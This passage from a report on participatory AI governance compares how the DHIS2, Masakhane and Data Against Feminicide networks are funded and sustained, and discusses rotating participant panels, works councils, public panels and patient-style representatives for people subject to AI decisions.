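That is slightly more than Norad's yearly average under the new agreement, but only about a ninth of the 2022 total, which also covered work in the countries themselves. Because contributions are voluntary, the actual sum will probably be lower.

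Linking money to influence also changes who participates. Those who pay can discuss priorities at annual workshops, attend a yearly forum and join working groups. Ministries and large charities can do this, but a clerk who enters figures in a rural clinic has to rely on her ministry or local group to pass on a complaint.

Still, the network is in good shape for one that has lost so much aid. The HISP Centre (2026) reports that seven more countries launched national health systems on DHIS2 in 2025. The Centre's June conference drew 371 people from 63 countries, including representatives of 27 ministries and other government bodies, according to *DHIS2 2026 Annual Conference and Climate & Health Academy* (HISP Centre, 2026).

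#### Masakhane

Masakhane, the community behind much work on African languages, used to have little money but now gives funding to others. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) dates its start to 2018 and credits it with training more than 100 African data scientists. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports that it has over 3,000 members on the messaging service Slack, though many of them may only read the messages.

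Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, identified 1,902 papers on language technology for African languages from the past two decades. The number per year rose sharply after 2019, when communities like Masakhane were becoming active. Better multilingual models arrived at about the same time, so the communities probably explain only part of the increase.

Masakhane now has a professional team, the African Languages Hub, with its own grant and finance managers. Masakhane plans for the Hub to develop data and tools for more than 50 languages over five years. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months from September 2025, or about $1.5 million a year.

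The Hub also runs LINGUA Africa, a programme with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org that offers grants of up to $250,000. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the Hub chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications. The Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement successful applicants* explains that some winners receive both money and computing power, while others receive only computing power.

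The community therefore has enough money until about the end of 2028, but it has become more dependent on a few large funders, two of them connected to companies that build AI. In the early years, ordinary members voted on the agendas of their own meetings, but it is unclear how much say they have over the Hub's grants.

#### Data Against Feminicide

Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women. Official records often miss it, so activists across the Americas record cases themselves. In August 2019, Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT, Silvana Fumega of an open-data organisation and Helena Suárez Val of a Uruguayan monitoring project began planning how to help these activists. Femicide Watch's *Data against femicide* lists their three aims as building an international community, making tools for finding cases in the media, and helping to standardise the data.

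The Data Against Feminicide project collects no data of its own (Fumega, *Data Against Feminicide*). It designed its tools with activists, according to *Data activism against feminicide* (Cruxên, Jungs de Almeida and D'Ignazio, 2023). One tool sends email alerts, and the project asks new users to get in touch so that the team can help them set it up. This help is valuable, but it makes the tool depend on someone answering new users' emails.

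The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Data Against Feminicide* listed the project as active in October 2025, and the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Data Against Feminicide* (2025) recommended it a month later. A directory listing is weak evidence that the alerts still work, so it is uncertain how active the project was in 2026. The activists would have a reason to keep recording killings without the project, because they were doing so before it existed.

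#### What the three have in common

Participants in all three networks do work that already matters to them. A health ministry needs its figures every month, and an activist wants to record killings whether or not researchers are involved. But a nurse at a workshop about discharge letters is mainly helping with somebody else's project. She might stay involved longer if the group also gave her something useful for her own job, such as a quick way to report a bad letter and get it corrected.

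This comparison includes only networks that survived, and others with the same features may have failed. It also gives little indication of how much money is enough, since DHIS2 had many millions and still ran short.

### New people or the same people each time

Organisers who continue a project after the first workshops have to decide whether to keep the same participants. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops in Britain about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Eight members of the public came to the first and six to the second, including a priest, journalists and retired people. They used materials such as Lego and Play-Doh to make models of agents they could imagine. At the third workshop, 43 people from government, companies, charities and research judged whether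 these ideas would work and when they might become possible.

Each of the three workshops had new participants. This brought in more points of view, but the people who had made the 14 models never heard the experts discuss them. The researchers think those participants might have benefited from that discussion and would like to involve the same people throughout in future. They hope this would also teach participants more about AI. They have not tested either idea, and there is no way to tell from these workshops how many people would have come back.

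Returning participants save time because they already know what a rubric is, and they can remember what the team promised last time. But they get tired, and they slowly start to think like the developers. After two years of meetings, a nurse may understand why the program struggles with long records and accept a letter it produced that would infuriate a newcomer.

In the 1980s, the Canadian secretaries' project reached a workable compromise by having six groups of secretaries take turns sending representatives. In all, 25 people took part, and the project paid for temporary staff to cover their work. The hospital could do something similar with a panel of six, replacing two members every six months. Each newcomer would serve for 18 months, four of the six members would always have taken part in the previous round, and 16 people would take part over three years. To test whether a letter is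 clear, however, the hospital should still find patients who have never seen one before.

### Making participation routine

A permanent arrangement could help with several of these problems because it does not depend on one grant or one enthusiast. Mushkani likewise treats participation as part of how a project is governed rather than as a feature of any single workshop. Some of these arrangements have a long history, but others have only been proposed.

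| Arrangement | Tried or proposed? |
|---|---|
| Works councils and workplace committees | Tried for decades, with legal backing |
| Public panels on AI | Tried as one-off panels; recurring forums proposed |
| Stronger public engagement by government departments | Some experience; wider use recommended |
| Patient representatives in drug regulation | Tried for decades, but not for AI |
| Representatives of people subject to AI decisions | Proposed in 2026 |
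| An enforceable right to take part in cities' AI decisions | Proposed |

#### Works councils and workplace committees

A works council is an elected body that represents a workplace's employees. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Since 2021, councils have also had the right to call in an expert when they have to assess an AI system. A council could therefore object to a program that recorded how long each nurse took to approve a letter, but it would probably have much less say over the wording of the letters.

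Norway's Work Environment Act of 1977 gave all employees the right to participate, including those outside the unions. A Norwegian researcher told Clement and colleagues that local committees sometimes worked so smoothly that unions saw no need to get involved. But Clement and colleagues describe such laws as broad frameworks within which people still have to work out a local strategy. In a Danish project, management approved meetings at the workplace only after the union pressured it.

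An employer who ignores these rights breaks the law, an advantage that no workshop can offer. But the rights cover only employees. The patients who have to understand the letters have no seat on a works council, and neither do people whose benefits applications an algorithm rejects.

#### Standing panels

In 2023 the British campaign group Connected by Data held a People's Panel on AI, in which 11 randomly selected members of the public studied AI governance during the government's AI safety summit and made recommendations. Tech Policy Press presents the panel as proof that the public can contribute as fast as AI policy develops. The example shows that organizers can form a panel quickly, but a panel that meets only once has no way to find out whether anyone followed its advice.

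*Co-Producing AI* reports proposals for more permanent arrangements, including regular town hall meetings, online forums and public innovation labs. Written charters would set out participants' roles, pay and rights to audit the system. A charter would make it harder for a new manager to quietly cancel the panel, but someone would still have to be willing to enforce it.

#### Duties on public bodies

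Departments that are free to decide whether to involve the public often find reasons not to. For Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), Judith Townend interviewed eight British civil servants and participation specialists in spring and summer 2026. They could start by discussing an imaginary case, which made it easier to be frank. Most described a culture in which officials feared opening their work to the public and the media. They also said that engagement needed senior supporters and a budget, and some saw the government's enthusiasm for AI as a chance to get engagement more widely accepted.

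The recommendations include realistic budgets, specialist staff, independent evaluation and career rewards for officials who do this work well. Career rewards would address a complaint that Groves and colleagues also heard in companies. Departments don't have to act on any of the recommendations, even if they agree with them. Eight people who have all worked on public engagement are also too small and similar a group to show how common the fear of it is across government.

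*The urban right to AI* goes further and proposes giving residents an enforceable right to take part when a city commissions or buys an AI system. The timing matters as much as the right, because a city that has not yet signed the contract can still demand changes or withdraw, whereas feedback after the launch may reach a supplier that has already been paid.

#### Representatives of people subject to AI decisions

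Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees suggested learning from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. During the AIDS epidemic, patients demanded that the agency take their experience into account. Its Patient Representative Program now recruits and trains patients to help decide how to design drug trials, what the trials should measure, and how to weigh a drug's risks against its benefits.

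Anna Lenhart proposes a similar scheme in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026). The scheme's members would represent people affected by important AI decisions, such as those on housing, jobs or bail. Lenhart suggests two trials in the US government. In one, representatives would help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, choose AI systems that make such decisions. In the other, they would help the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards. Congress could also provide for representatives in new AI laws.

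The FDA's experience shows that an agency can train lay people and involve them in technical decisions for decades. It is weaker evidence that this would work for AI, because a company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug, and most AI systems need no such approval. An agency can refuse to buy an AI system, so government purchasing is a sensible place to start. The representatives would have real influence only if officials had to answer their objections before signing a contract.

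The forty hospitals could try this without a new law. Besides making renewal depend on the joint group's tests, their contracts could require the supplier to respond in writing to every failure and could set aside part of the fee to fund the panel. If the supplier then behaved like the one in Florence, the hospitals could stop paying.
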